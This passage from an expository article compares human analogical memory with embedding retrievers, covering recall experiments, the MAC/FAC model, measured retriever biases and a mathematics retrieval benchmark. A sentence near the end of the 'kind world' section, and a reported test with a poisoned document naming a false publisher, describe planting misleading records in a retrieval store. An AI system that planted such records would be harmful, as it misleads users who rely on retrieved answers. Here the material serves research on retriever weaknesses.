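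Students recalled the pangolins about equally often whether they had read the bark story (42%) or not (41%). But the bark story seems to have interfered with using the pangolins to explain the flowering. Of the 19 students who recalled the pangolins and had never read about the bark, 12 applied the explanation to the tree, compared with 3 of the 15 who recalled both stories. These groups are small, and the bark story shared some structure with the problem, as real surface matches often do.

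### Films and scandals

Minervino and Trench used films that people had seen long before the experiment, to avoid both the shallow reading of laboratory stories and the short list of candidates. They recruited adults in Argentina for what looked like a study of text comprehension. In the text, geologists recreate the quakes of one of Saturn's moons in the Arizona desert and plan to invite other geologists to watch. An engineer warns that such projects can escape human control. The engineer then inspects the site in a helicopter flown by a rescue firefighter, the safety barrier begins to fail, and the authorities cancel the project.

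The story has the plot of *Jurassic Park*, with earthquakes in place of dinosaurs. Its earthquake, geologists and helicopter pilot come from *San Andreas*, in which a rescue firefighter flies through a disaster zone to save his daughter. The researchers asked people whether any films had come to mind while they read, and only afterwards tested their knowledge of the two plots. Among the 50 who knew both films, 52% had thought of *San Andreas* and 14% of *Jurassic Park*.

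People may watch a film scene by scene without forming a compact idea of its plot, so Minervino and Trench repeated the test with news events. In the new text, an animal protection association in Ottawa bans beaver hunting and encourages wealthy families to adopt beavers in their gated neighbourhoods. Then it emerges that members of the association have been hunting beavers themselves. They apologise, but the association loses credibility.

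This matches a scandal from 2021, when Argentines learned that the president's partner had held a birthday party during a lockdown the president had imposed. The surface match is an event in which capybaras, which are giant rodents, invaded a gated community near Buenos Aires. Of the 52 people who knew both events, 38.5% thought of the capybaras and 5.8% of the party. *Surface matches prevail over distant analogs during retrieval* (2024), a journal article with the same two designs, also concludes that surface similarity dominates.

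These experiments come closer to ordinary remembering than a test on a list of clips, because nobody told participants to search their memory, let alone where to look. The researchers also confirmed that participants had both candidates in memory. Their weakness is that each experiment used only one text and one pair of candidates, and *San Andreas* might be an unusually easy film to think of while reading about earthquakes.

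### Memories from people's own lives

Raynal and colleagues instead let people report any personal memory in their 2026 study. Their 133 Geneva students read five one-sentence anecdotes and could report up to three memories for each. In one anecdote, the narrator dislikes a sweater received as a present but keeps quiet about it. Of the 502 memories reported, 319 resembled the anecdote in both surface and structure, such as memories of other unwanted clothes. Another 59 were distant analogues, which shared only the structure, and 15 shared only surface features.

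Unwanted clothes are common presents, so surface and structure both lead to the same memories. For the next experiment, the researchers chose less common combinations. They replaced the sweater with a pen for university, and a broken promise to go to the gym with a broken promise to knit. A new group of 81 students reported 311 memories, of which 211 were distant analogues, 24 were alike in both ways and 16 were surface matches. Another 11 shared the surface and part of the structure, and counting them as surface matches would change the result little. The group's earlier paper, *Structural similarity superiority in a free-recall* (Raynal, Clément and Sander, 2018), also found an advantage for structure.

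Unlike the Argentine group, these researchers did not check which memories people had available. Few students may have had a memory about knitting, or about seaweed that brings luck on boat trips, which could explain a lack of surface matches for those anecdotes. This explanation is less convincing for the pen anecdote, since university students must have many memories of pens and universities, yet none reported a surface match. Perhaps those memories seemed too dull to mention. Each anecdote also had only two surface details, and the researchers say that surface matches might compete better in texts with more objects.

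### A model that tries to explain both results

Raynal and Sander proposed in 2025 that both patterns are real and arise under different conditions. They based their model, ADAPTER (As Deep As Possible Target Encoding and Retrieval), on a review of about a hundred studies from the past fifty years. Neuroscience News' *Memory Chooses Meaning Over Surface Similarities* gives the abstract for the model.

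According to the model, people encode a situation with the deepest category they have available, and that encoding determines what they recall. Suppose you invite a friend to a restaurant and the friend claims to have another appointment. If you understand this as an excuse, you may remember the time you blamed a sore knee to get out of sports training. If you don't have that category, you encode only the friend and the restaurant, and may remember a dinner there a few weeks ago. The circumstances of encoding also matter, as does the prominence of surface and structural details in the description.

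This would explain why students working on the radiation problem so rarely think of the general, since most people have no everyday category for weak forces that converge on a target. It also fits the better recall of experts. Wharton and colleagues also warned that their results depended on familiar social themes, and that the same students would probably have shown no effect with themes from physics or law.

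The Argentine experiments also offer some support. An earlier version of Leon and colleagues' experiment used a tree that flowers every nine years and pangolins that breed every four, both of which fit the idea of a long cycle. Among students who had read both the pangolin story and the bark story, 35% recalled the pangolins and 15% the bark. In the version with a single flowering, which was meant to remove the shared category, 42% recalled the pangolins and 51% the bark. The researchers had also changed the stories in other ways, so the category may not be the only reason for the difference. *Retrieval of Analogous Events Belonging to the Same Schema-Governed Category* reports that people preferred to recall events from the same category as the new one, and that finer similarities then influenced which of those events they recalled.

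It is harder to explain why hardly anyone thought of the lockdown party, since a leader who breaks the rules everyone else must follow is surely as familiar as an excuse. Raynal and colleagues answer that the beaver and capybara stories share some structure, because in both the authorities help a species recover its habitat. That seems unconvincing, since the residents near Buenos Aires wanted the authorities to do something about the capybaras.

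They explain the film result differently, classing the reproduction of dangerous natural phenomena as an unfamiliar structure. But it might be familiar to anyone who knows the story of Frankenstein. If researchers decide only after seeing the results whether a category was familiar, or whether a surface match had hidden structure, ADAPTER can fit almost any outcome.

A fair test would first check that participants put the cue and the distant analogue in the same familiar category, and have independent raters confirm that the surface match shares events with the cue but no structure. If people still recalled the surface match more often, that would count against the model. It would also count against the model if novices who have no category for the principle involved often recalled distant analogues. The University of Geneva's *Content or form* announced the model under the heading "The end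 of a debate", but neither group has yet reported such a test.

Both groups now agree on some points. They find that cases alike in both surface and structure come to mind most easily. Forbus, Gentner and Law (1994), whose *MAC/FAC* model is built around a surface-led search, accept that people are sometimes reminded of cases that share only structure. Raynal and colleagues accept that surface details help determine which member of a category a person recalls.

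Both groups also expect surface similarity to dominate retrieval when the structure is unfamiliar. Medical Xpress (2020) quoted the Geneva and Paris group as saying that superficial clues take precedence only "out of ignorance". For example, a pupil who is new to a type of calculation may not see that a problem about a bakery needs the same method as an earlier one about a sporting event.

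## Why would a memory system search by surface features first?

People judge structural similarity fairly well once two cases are in front of them, but their memories search by surface features first. Forbus and colleagues explained that comparing the structure of two cases takes a lot of computation, and a memory holds far too many cases to do it for each one. In their MAC/FAC model (short for "many are called but few are chosen"), a filter that needs little computation scores every stored case, and a structural matcher then processes only the few with the highest scores.

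Matching structure takes a lot of computation because there are so many ways to pair things up. Two stories with ten characters and objects each allow about 3.6 million one-to-one pairings. Gentner and Forbus (2025) note that the computation needed for such problems generally grows exponentially with the size of the descriptions. Programs take shortcuts to keep a single comparison manageable, but it still takes far longer than a comparison by the filter. On an IBM workstation of the early 1990s, the structural matcher needed about 4 seconds for a pair of stories and the filter about 0.002 seconds. At those speeds, checking 100,000 memories would take the filter just over three minutes and the matcher more than four and a half days.

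Many programs for case-based reasoning, which solve problems by adapting old cases, avoided that scan by filing each case in advance under abstract themes. If human memory worked this way, people would usually find the best structural match, but in the hawk experiments they did not. A memory could also rely on the filter alone, but a single number doesn't show which parts of two cases correspond, so there would be nothing to carry over to the new problem.

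### The filter

Both stages need the cases in a formal notation. ATTACK(hunter, hawk) is a relation between two objects, and BIRD(hawk) is an attribute of one object. ATTACK, BIRD and the higher-order relation CAUSE are all predicates. A case's content vector lists how often each predicate occurs in the case, but leaves out which object plays which role and which event caused which.

The filter (the MAC stage) works as follows:

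1. It counts the predicates in the new case and scales the resulting vector to length 1.
2. It computes the dot product of this vector with the vector of every stored case. The result is the same cosine score as in a word-based search, with concepts in place of words.
3. It passes on the case with the highest score and any others within 10% of that score.

The dot product is a rough estimate of how much of two descriptions the matcher could align. If one description contains three CAUSE statements and the other contains two, there are six ways to pair them, and CAUSE adds 3 × 2 = 6 to the dot product before scaling. The estimate is usually too high because many of the pairs are incompatible.

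Other versions directly limit how many cases get through. The strategy-game program in *Qualitative Event Perception* (2024) passes on the best case and at most two others.

### The matcher

The second stage (FAC) runs a program called the structure-mapping engine, or SME, on each surviving case. SME dates from 1986 and is still in use. It builds a comparison from small matches upwards:

1. **Local matches.** SME pairs statements that have the same predicate, and then pairs their arguments. At this point an object can have several partners.
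2. **Consistent groups.** SME combines local matches that obey two rules. Each item can have only one partner, and if two statements match, their arguments must match in the same roles.
3. **Scores.** Every match starts with a small score and passes a fraction of it down to the matches between its arguments. Matches that belong to a deep, connected system therefore collect more than isolated ones.
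4. **Merging.** SME starts from the highest-scoring group and adds others that are consistent with it. This avoids trying every combination, at the risk of missing the very best one.

Gentner and Forbus illustrate the two rules with "Fido chased Fluffy. Likewise, Fluffy chased Squeaky." The two chases match, so Fido corresponds to Fluffy and Fluffy to Squeaky. Fluffy cannot also correspond to herself, although she is the same animal in both sentences.

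The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) prefers to match relations that are connected to each other, a preference called systematicity. For example, water flows from a beaker to a vial because the pressure in the beaker is higher. The beaker is also wider. Heat flows from hot coffee to an ice cube, and the coffee has the higher temperature. SME could match the difference in temperature with the difference in width, but it chooses the difference in pressure because pressure belongs to the causal system that includes the flow. This match produces the candidate inference that the difference in temperature causes the heat to flow.

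For retrieval, Forbus and colleagues let SME count shared attributes as well as relations, so a case that is similar in both ways scores highest. The system then returns the best match and any others within 10% of its score.

### An example with three stored stories

A simplified version of the hawk stories shows what each stage contributes. In the new story, a hunter's attack leads a bird to give him feathers, and the gift leads him to promise peace:

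- CAUSE(ATTACK(hunter, bird), GIVE(bird, hunter))
- CAUSE(GIVE(bird, hunter), PROMISE(hunter, bird))

The description also has the attributes HUNTER and BIRD. Its content vector therefore has a 2 for CAUSE and a 1 for each of the other five predicates, and its length is √(4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 3.

Memory holds three stories, each similar in some way to an original story about a hunter and a bird. The first has the same kinds of characters and the same chain of causes. The second has the same characters and events, but in a different order that makes it a story of betrayal, in which a promise leads to a gift and the gift makes an attack possible. The third has the same chain of causes as the original, but involves a kingdom and a republic instead of a hunter and a bird.

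For the structural score, suppose every match starts with 1 point and adds half of its points to each match between its arguments. The score is the total over all matches.

| Stored story | Chain of causes | Filter score | Structural score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter and bird | attack → gift → promise | 1.00 | 17 |
| Hunter and bird (betrayal) | promise → gift → attack | 1.00 | 11 |
| Kingdom and republic | attack → gift → promise | 0.78 | 14 |

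The two hunter stories have identical content vectors, so no filter based on these counts could separate them, but the matcher can. To match "the attack caused the gift" with "the promise caused the gift", it would have to pair an attack with a promise, which are different relations. The other possible pairs of causal links fail in the same way. The betrayal story earns points for its three events, its two characters and their attributes, but none for causes. Its score of 11 is well below 90% of the top score of 17, so the matcher returns only the first story.

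If the first story is removed from memory, the model returns the betrayal story. The kingdom story shares CAUSE, ATTACK, GIVE and PROMISE with the new one but neither attribute, so its filter score is (4 + 1 + 1 + 1) / (3 × 3) = 0.78. This is below the cut-off of 0.90, which is 90% of the best score, so only the betrayal story passes. The matcher would have given the kingdom story 14 points and the betrayal story 11, but the filter removes the kingdom story before the matcher can score it. Rerankers in modern search systems have the same limit.

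### How well the model fits the human data

Forbus and colleagues encoded nine of the twenty sets of hawk stories and ran the model on them. In one simulation, memory held the nine original stories and nine distractors, and the new stories were the cues. In another, memory held four variants of each original, and the originals were the cues.

| What cue and stored story shared | People, experiment 2 | Model, 18 stories in memory | Model, 36 stories in memory |
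|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, events and causes | 56% | 100% | 78% |
| Objects and events | 53% | 89% | 44% |
| Events and causes | 12% | 67% | 22% |
| Events alone | 9% | not tested | 0% |

The model reproduces the order of the human results but not their size. With 18 stories in memory, it retrieved analogies more than five times as often as people did. Forbus and colleagues acknowledge that the model's task was easier, because people had more stories to remember, a delay before the test and a lifetime of other memories. The researchers counted only the order as a test of the model.

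They also varied the cut-offs to find out what produced the order. The order appeared when the filter passed cases within 10% or 20% of the best score and the matcher's own cut-off was at least 10%. With a filter cut-off of 1%, the model never retrieved analogies. At 30% or more, it retrieved them at least as often as surface matches, unless the matcher's cut-off was only 1%. In this model, then, the surface bias comes from keeping the filter narrow, which also keeps the amount of computation low.

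The version of the filter that worked counts relations as well as surface attributes, but ignores how they connect. When the researchers built content vectors from attributes only, no combination of cut-offs reproduced the human order. Vectors built from relations only could reproduce it, but the matcher then had to examine about half of the stored stories.

A study of proverbs by Schumacher and Gentner gives some independent support for two separate stages. People read a list of proverbs and then new ones that resembled them in either wording or meaning. Those who wrote down whatever came to mind recalled about twice as many surface matches as structural ones. Others were told to report only structural matches, and as many as possible. They reported far fewer surface matches but no more structural ones. Apparently, people could choose to reject poor matches but could not recall more good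 ones by trying.

The matcher can also overturn the filter's ranking. When Forbus and colleagues searched a collection of Shakespeare's plays for a match to *Hamlet*, the filter ranked *Othello* first and also passed *Macbeth*, *Romeo and Juliet* and *Julius Caesar*. The matcher put *Romeo and Juliet* first with 6.79 points and *Othello* last with 2.67. Even 6.79 was a weak match compared with the 16.51 that *West Side Story*, a retelling of *Romeo and Juliet*, scored against that play.

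ARCS, a rival to MAC/FAC, sets up a network of possible correspondences with every stored case that shares a related predicate. It took roughly a hundred times as long as MAC/FAC on the same material, and on the hawk stories it ranked surface matches below matches in events alone. But unlike MAC/FAC, ARCS can model competition between stored cases, which affects what people recall.

The descriptions are a weak point because researchers wrote them by hand. *FAME* (2023) quotes a criticism from 1992 that such descriptions make the common structure "immediately apparent", which may be another reason the model found so many analogies. If two stories about different subjects both contain ATTACK and GIVE, whoever wrote the descriptions has already noticed that a missile and an arrow play the same role. Gentner and Forbus reply that for the past two decades SME has mostly worked on descriptions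 produced by other programs.

MAC/FAC also depends on findings about human memory that psychologists now dispute, as Gentner acknowledges. If the Geneva and Paris group is right that people recall by structure whenever the structure is familiar, the model would have to explain this by what people encode, not by how they search.

### The cost in accuracy

Hinrichs, Dunham and Forbus (2021), in *Analogical Learning in Tactical Decision Games*, measured how far the filter's results differ from those of a full structural search. Their program suggested military tasks by analogy with a library of 16 solved exercises, each encoded as 500 to 1,000 facts. For 12 problems, they compared the cases MAC/FAC retrieved with the ranking SME produced when it compared every case. MAC/FAC was off by an average of 12% of the library's size, or about two places in the ranking. The error rose to 16% when SME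 also had to match friendly forces with friendly forces, a constraint the retrieval stage did not have.

Matching by relations alone also caused errors. An early version of the program could assign a wood to cross a river and seize a city, because the wood occupied the right position in the structure. Hinrichs and colleagues fixed this by allowing units to match only units, and terrain only terrain. An object's type counts as a surface feature in most analogies, but here it determined whether the plan made sense.

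A similarity score can be quick to compute and still reflect structure. Plate (1993), in *Estimating analogical similarity by dot-products of Holographic Reduced Representations*, described vectors that encode which object fills which role, so a simple dot product reflects structural similarity as well. The need to limit computation therefore explains why a memory would need a fast first stage, but not why that stage must discard the connections between relations. Still, *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part II* (2021), which covers this family of methods, calls MAC/FAC and ARCS the most influential models of analogical retrieval.

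A case missed in one search may be found in a later one. Forbus and colleagues point out that people usually search more than once and may describe the problem differently the second time. They consider irrelevant results a greater danger than missed cases in a large memory, because the matcher has to spend time on each one.

### The kind world argument

Gentner and colleagues suggest that similar-looking cases are usually useful because, in much of our experience, things that look alike also share an underlying structure. They call this the kind world hypothesis. Something that looks like a tiger probably is one, and will behave like one. A person who has ridden one bicycle can ride the next without working out what the two have in common mechanically. If the hypothesis is right, a narrow filter based on surface features is a reasonable design for a memory system.

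The Geneva study of personal memories fits this, since anecdotes about common situations mostly reminded people of cases that were similar in both surface features and underlying structure. The study probably overestimates the correlation between the two, though, because people may not have mentioned memories that seemed irrelevant.

Gentner and colleagues also argue that searching by surface features may suit people who are still learning. Beginners don't yet know which relations matter in a subject, so if they stored only an abstract version of each case, they might discard details that later turn out to be important. Objects are a safer basis for retrieval because people's ideas of them change less as they learn. A student whose theory of motion changes completely will still recognise a pulley. These are conjectures about why the bias might be useful, and Gentner and colleagues also allow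 that it could be left over from an earlier stage of evolution.

### When the shortcut stops paying

In an unfamiliar subject, surface features are a less reliable guide, but people may have nothing better to search by. Forbus and colleagues suggest that experts do better because they describe different cases with the same relational terms, which then count in the content vectors. Suppose an experienced negotiator uses the same search procedure as before, but also encodes APPEASE and REPAY in both the new hunter story and the kingdom story, though not in the betrayal. The best match is still missing from memory. The kingdom story's filter score rises from 0.78 to 0.82, while the betrayal's falls from 1.00 to 0.90. The cut-off is now 0.81, so the kingdom story just passes, and the matcher then ranks it first.

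The correlation also fails when someone disguises a problem, as teachers do when they put a familiar method into a new story to test whether pupils understand it. The hawk experiments similarly varied surface and structure independently. Their results show what people recall when only one of the two matches, but not how often that happens in ordinary life.

Finally, the kind world argument depends on nobody having arranged the stored cases to mislead. If other people can write to the store, an attacker who can guess the queries can add a harmful record whose surface features match them. Matching surface features can be enough to pass the filter, since the betrayal story got a perfect score without sharing any causal links with the new story.

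## What makes embedding models rank by wording?

MAC/FAC's filter ignores how relations connect by design, but embedding models have no such rule. An embedding model is a neural network that processes the words of a text in order, so it could in principle give similar vectors to two texts with the same causal structure. In practice, wording strongly affects which texts score highest. Researchers have measured this effect in some detail but are less certain what causes it.

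### Which documents retrievers prefer

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested several biases of embedding retrievers one at a time. They started from Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked facts that link two entities, such as a video game and its publisher. Templates turned these facts into questions. Each test used 250 questions, and each question came with two documents that differed in one respect:

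- **Short.** One document is a single sentence that answers a question about the *Simpsons* episode "Lost Verizon". The other adds the rest of the article.
- **Early.** The sentence with the answer comes first in one document and last in the other.
- **Repeated.** One document keeps mentioning the person in the question, while the other mentions him less often.
- **Literal.** The question asks when "Seyhun" was born. One document uses that spelling, and the other has "Houshang Seyhoun".

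Both documents contained the answer in all four tests, yet the retrievers scored the short, early, repeated and literal versions higher. Fayyaz and colleagues reported each preference as a t-statistic, the average difference in score divided by its standard error. It measures how consistent a preference is, not how large, and a value above about 2 is statistically significant. On the literal test, Dragon+, one of the best retrievers in the study, had a t-statistic of 16.6.

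A further test compared a document that contained the answer with one that did not. Most of the retrievers ranked the document with the answer higher, but often less consistently than they favored the surface cues. The original version of Contriever tended to favor the document without the answer.

The researchers then combined several biases. For a question about who publishes *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one document gave the game's name twice and added a sentence about its mixed reviews. The other named the publisher, but in the middle of eight sentences about a town in Nigeria. The six main retrievers chose the document with the answer between 0.4% and 2.4% of the time. ColBERTv2, which stores a vector for every token (a word or part of a word), chose it 7.6% of the time, and ReasonIR-8B, a retriever trained for reasoning, 8.0%.

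This test is extreme because a single vector for the second document would reasonably represent a Nigerian town. It shows how badly retrieval can fail but doesn't measure how often it fails.

The effect on answers depended on what the preferred document said. With the document that named the publisher, the language model GPT-4o answered 93.6% of such questions correctly. With the document about reviews, accuracy was close to its level with no document. A poisoned version, to which the researchers added a false publisher, lowered performance by 34% compared with giving no document. Five of the six retrievers always preferred the poisoned document to the one with the right answer, and the sixth did so 98.8% of the time. The 34% drop therefore measures the harm from a false statement that retrievers favour, not from surface similarity alone.

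Only the literal and repeated tests are directly about wording. The other two are about which parts of a document influence its vector. All four used simple factual questions, so they don't show how a retriever would rank a distant analogue.

### Do newer retrievers share these biases?

Most of these retrievers date from 2021 to 2023. Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Masking or Mitigating?*, repeated the four tests on retrievers of the same generation and found a significant bias in 21 of 24 combinations of retriever and test. When a language model reworded the query first, the average t-statistic fell by 54%, from 8.72 to 4.02. This drop overstates the improvement, because it came from more variable scores, which lower a t-statistic even if the average preference stays the same. Rewording also failed when several biases were combined.

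The evidence on newer models is better for the effect of an answer's position. *PosIR* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of these models on questions whose answers lay at known places in a document. It measured sensitivity as 1 minus the ratio of a model's worst score to its best across those places, so 0 means that position makes no difference. Average sensitivity rose from 0.18 for documents of up to 512 tokens to 0.41 for those of about 1,500 to 2,000, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B's rose from 0.12 to 0.34. Most models favoured the beginning of the document, but NV-Embed-v2 favoured the end and its sensitivity reached 0.81.

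*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on literal matching. Its test uses questions such as "who likes apples?" to search short lists of what invented people like. Replacing the items in the lists with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", lowered the score of a Qwen3 embedding model by 38.9% and that of a keyword search by more than 89%. Newer embedding models therefore still depend on exact words, though much less than keyword search does. Some of the replacements were broader terms, which may account for part of the drop in scores.

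### One vector for every possible question

An embedding retriever computes each record's vector in advance, so the same vector has to serve every question someone might ask. The record of the food pantry that gave families separate times might help someone asking about queues, volunteers, charity or Saturday opening hours. A reranker can score the record by what matters for the question at hand.

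Weller and colleagues proved a limit on what single vectors can do. Suppose a store holds n texts, and for every possible set of k texts there should be a query that returns exactly that set, with a gap of at least 2γ between the scores of the texts inside and outside it. The vectors, all of length 1, then need at least this many entries:

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

Here C(n, k) is the number of possible sets. Each set needs its own query vector, these vectors must lie a minimum distance apart, and a space with d dimensions can hold only a limited number of them. For a million texts, sets of 100 and a gap of 0.2, the minimum is 425 dimensions. For sets of 1,000, it is 3,296, close to the 4,096 dimensions of the largest embeddings commonly used in research.

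The same researchers found that embedding models searching 50,000 lists struggled to place even 20% of the relevant ones in the first 100 results. In a small version of the test with 46 lists, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given all the lists and questions at once.

The theorem may not explain much of what happens in practice. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) proves that the dimension needed for the best possible embeddings grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) kept the stored vectors of real collections unchanged and calculated the best query vector for each question. On nearly all the datasets, these vectors would have retrieved at least 95% of the relevant texts, while the models' own query vectors rarely retrieved more than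 50%.

The difficulty may therefore lie in turning a question into the right vector. A Qwen3 model was trained further on hard questions that often share few keywords with the relevant texts. It then retrieved 98% of the relevant texts for the questions it had trained on, but only 25% for new ones.

But a high ceiling doesn't show that the stored vectors represent structure. If all vectors have the same length, a query vector identical to a text's vector will rank that text first, whatever the vector represents. The theatre record also has an ideal query vector, but embedding the pantry organiser's question will not produce it.

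Keeping several vectors per text removes some of these limits. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) cites a result that averaging a text's vectors gives worse retrieval, by one measure, than keeping them separate. In the test with lists of likes, Wikum and colleagues trained a retriever with one vector per token. It found 99.8% of the relevant lists for new questions, while the Qwen3 model found 6.8%. But such a retriever matches terms in the query with terms in the text, so it works well when they share words and does little to find analogous texts that use different words.

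### What averaging loses

Many models produce a text's vector by averaging the vectors of its tokens. A plain average cannot record order. Suppose a model represents the events of the hawk stories by two numbers each: attack is (3, 0), gift is (0, 3) and promise is (3, 3). In the original story, the attack leads to the gift and the gift to the promise:

((3, 0) + (0, 3) + (3, 3)) / 3 = (2, 2)

The betrayal story goes from promise to gift to attack. It has the same three vectors, so its average is also (2, 2), and the cosine similarity of the two stories is 1. Averaging also loses who did what to whom, since "the hunter attacked the bird" and "the bird attacked the hunter" contain the same words.

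Real encoders reduce this effect because they adjust each token's vector for its position and the surrounding words before averaging. We can imitate this crudely by adding half of the previous event's original vector to each event's vector. The first story then becomes (3, 0), (1.5, 3) and (3, 4.5), with an average of (2.5, 2.5). The betrayal becomes (3, 3), (1.5, 4.5) and (3, 1.5), with an average of (2.5, 3). The averages now differ, but their cosine similarity is still 0.996.

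Trained embedding models can score two sentences as similar even when a small change reverses the meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about grant funding that "may be available". Changing the phrase to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, and negating one of the sentences gave 0.98.

However, averaging is unlikely to be the main cause of the measured biases. Four of the six main retrievers that Fayyaz and colleagues tested use the vector of a special marker at the start of the text instead of an average, and they showed the same kinds of bias. Fayyaz and colleagues suspect that both methods let unrelated sentences dilute the relevant one, which would explain the preference for short documents. Zeng and colleagues found no clear link between position bias and either a model's size or the way it combines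 its token vectors.

### What training rewards

Developers usually train embedding models by contrast. The model receives a batch of text pairs that belong together, and training raises the similarity within each pair relative to the similarity between texts from different pairs. *Training Sparse Mixture Of Experts Text Embedding Models* (2025) gives the usual loss, which for one query q and its partner d is:

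loss = −log( e^(s(q, d)/τ) / Σ e^(s(q, d′)/τ) )

Here s is the similarity score, the sum runs over d and all the other candidate texts d′ in the batch, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates high scores from low ones. The loss is small whenever the right partner scores well above the rest, regardless of why it does.

The pairs typically share both topic and words. According to *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy* (2025), the developers of three well-known models paired web page titles with their text, paper titles with their abstracts, and forum questions with their answers. Some developers even select for shared words. *StaRSE* (2026) describes a Russian embedding model whose developers paired neighbouring sentences and discarded pairs with too few words in common.

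Suppose a training batch contains a question about a queue at a food pantry, the matching answer and 47 texts about football, tax and other subjects. The word "pantry" is enough to find the right answer, so the model gains little from learning what caused the queue. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a Romanian model trained with 47 such alternatives, acknowledges that a model can exploit shared vocabulary, names and phrasing in these pairs. Developers often add "hard negatives", wrong answers that resemble the right one, which make topic alone less useful. But the training data would still rarely match a text about a theatre with one about a pantry.

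Training data can create a bias of this general kind, as an experiment on position shows. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, generated questions that only the beginning, middle or end of a Wikipedia article could answer. They trained eight models on each kind of question and on an even mixture. Every model came to favour the position used in its training. They measured this with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards ranking the right text near the top. When the answer was near the start, for instance, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.67 after training on beginnings and 0.42 after training on ends. When the answer came late, it scored 0.41 after training on beginnings and 0.70 after training on ends.

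Training on the even mixture reduced sensitivity to position by 56% to 87%. The researchers tried four ways of combining token vectors in one of the models, and its preference for position followed the training data each time. They suggest that models learn position as a shortcut whenever it helps to identify the right text.

Shared wording could become a shortcut in the same way, but Yu and colleagues varied position, not wording. A direct test would be to train the same model separately on pairs with high and low word overlap, keeping topics and meanings alike. The two versions of Contriever offer weaker support. The original, trained on pairs of segments from the same document without questions, failed to favour documents that contained the answer. A later version from the same developers, trained on real questions and relevant passages, did better.

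Training on other kinds of pairs can produce a different kind of similarity. *From Topic to Transition Structure* (2026) trained a model on passages that occur near each other in a text, whether or not they are alike, and reports that the model's embedding space is organised by how texts move from one passage to the next rather than by their content.

### Where topic and logic appear inside a model

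Even if training rewards topic and wording, a model might still represent logical structure without using it for retrieval. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for such structure in ordinary language models. The researchers wrote 30 logical arguments of 8 to 16 steps and restated them on 20 topics, such as weather and sports, and in four languages. For each step, they averaged the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes internally for each token, to get a single position. They then subtracted each position from the next to get the change between steps.

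The table shows the average cosine similarity between Qwen3 0.6B embeddings of arguments that share one property. In the last two columns, the arguments' steps are in random order.

| What the arguments share | Positions | Changes | Positions, shuffled | Changes, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Topic | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Language | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.04 |

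Positions depended strongly on language, and slightly more on topic than on logic. Changes in position depended most on logic, and the similarity between changes that shared the same logic almost vanished when the steps were shuffled. Five other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, gave much the same pattern.

The hawk example shows why the changes can hold information that an average loses. Both stories average (2, 2), but the original's vectors change by (−3, 3) from attack to gift and then by (3, 0) from gift to promise, while the betrayal's change by (−3, 0) and then (3, −3). A retriever that stores one vector per text has no series of changes to compare, so the model may capture the structure even though the search can't use it. This is a conjecture, because Zhou and colleagues didn't test trained retrievers or use the changes to search for anything, and a similarity of 0.17 is low.

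*The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) also found relational information inside language models. In the middle layers, a simple classifier became increasingly able to separate analogous stories from misleading ones. In analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D", the models sometimes represented the relation between A and B but failed to apply it to C.

Smaller models may not represent the structure of whole stories well enough for any search method to use it. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) tested how well models could rank stories by whether they illustrated the same proverb. On a scale from 0 to 1, the cosine similarity of hidden states from small Llama models scored 0.32, and classifiers trained to find the structure in those states scored only 0.35. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.82 when asked to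 rate the stories directly. They are more capable and could compare the stories side by side, so it is unclear which advantage mattered more. But the small Llama models also scored only 0.35 when asked directly, so cosine similarity was probably not the only problem.

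## How often do embedding retrievers miss the structural match?

Texts with similar structure usually have similar wording, so a good search result doesn't show which of the two the retriever matched. To find out, researchers build collections in which the closest match in wording is not the closest match in structure. Mathematics suits this purpose because two problems can look quite different and still be provably equivalent, while changing one symbol can turn a hard problem into a trivial one.

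Wen, Zainal and colleagues (2026) give an example in *MATHNET*. The equations x² + y² = 1 and √(a² + b²) = 1 both describe a circle, while x + y = 1 describes a line. Retrieval models often rank the line's equation closer to the first equation than the other circle's equation, because it shares more symbols with the first.

### One problem in five versions

Wen and colleagues collected 30,676 olympiad problems from the official booklets of 47 countries. To build a retrieval test called MathNet-Retrieve, they had the language model Gemini 3 Flash write variants of about 15,000 of these problems. Some variants are mathematically equivalent to the original, with three levels of disguise. Others are near-misses, which keep most of the wording but change the mathematics, such as a sign or an exponent, so that the problem should need a different method. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 then checked each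 original paired with its variant, and the researchers kept the pairs on which both models agreed.

The table shows one problem from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, with the wording slightly shortened.

| Version | Problem |
|---|---|
| Original | Find all positive integers n such that, for every divisor d of n, d + 1 divides n or is prime. |
| Easy equivalent | Determine all m ≥ 1 such that, for every divisor k of m, k + 1 is prime or divides m. |
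| Medium equivalent | Determine all positive integers n such that, for every divisor d of n, n ≡ 0 (mod d + 1) or d + 1 has exactly two divisors. |
| Hard equivalent | A theatre manager arranges n seats in a grid. For every row length d that divides n, the next length, d + 1, is prime or also divides n. Find all such n. |
| Near-miss | Find all positive integers n such that, for every square d² that divides n + 1, d − 1 divides n or d + 1 is prime. |

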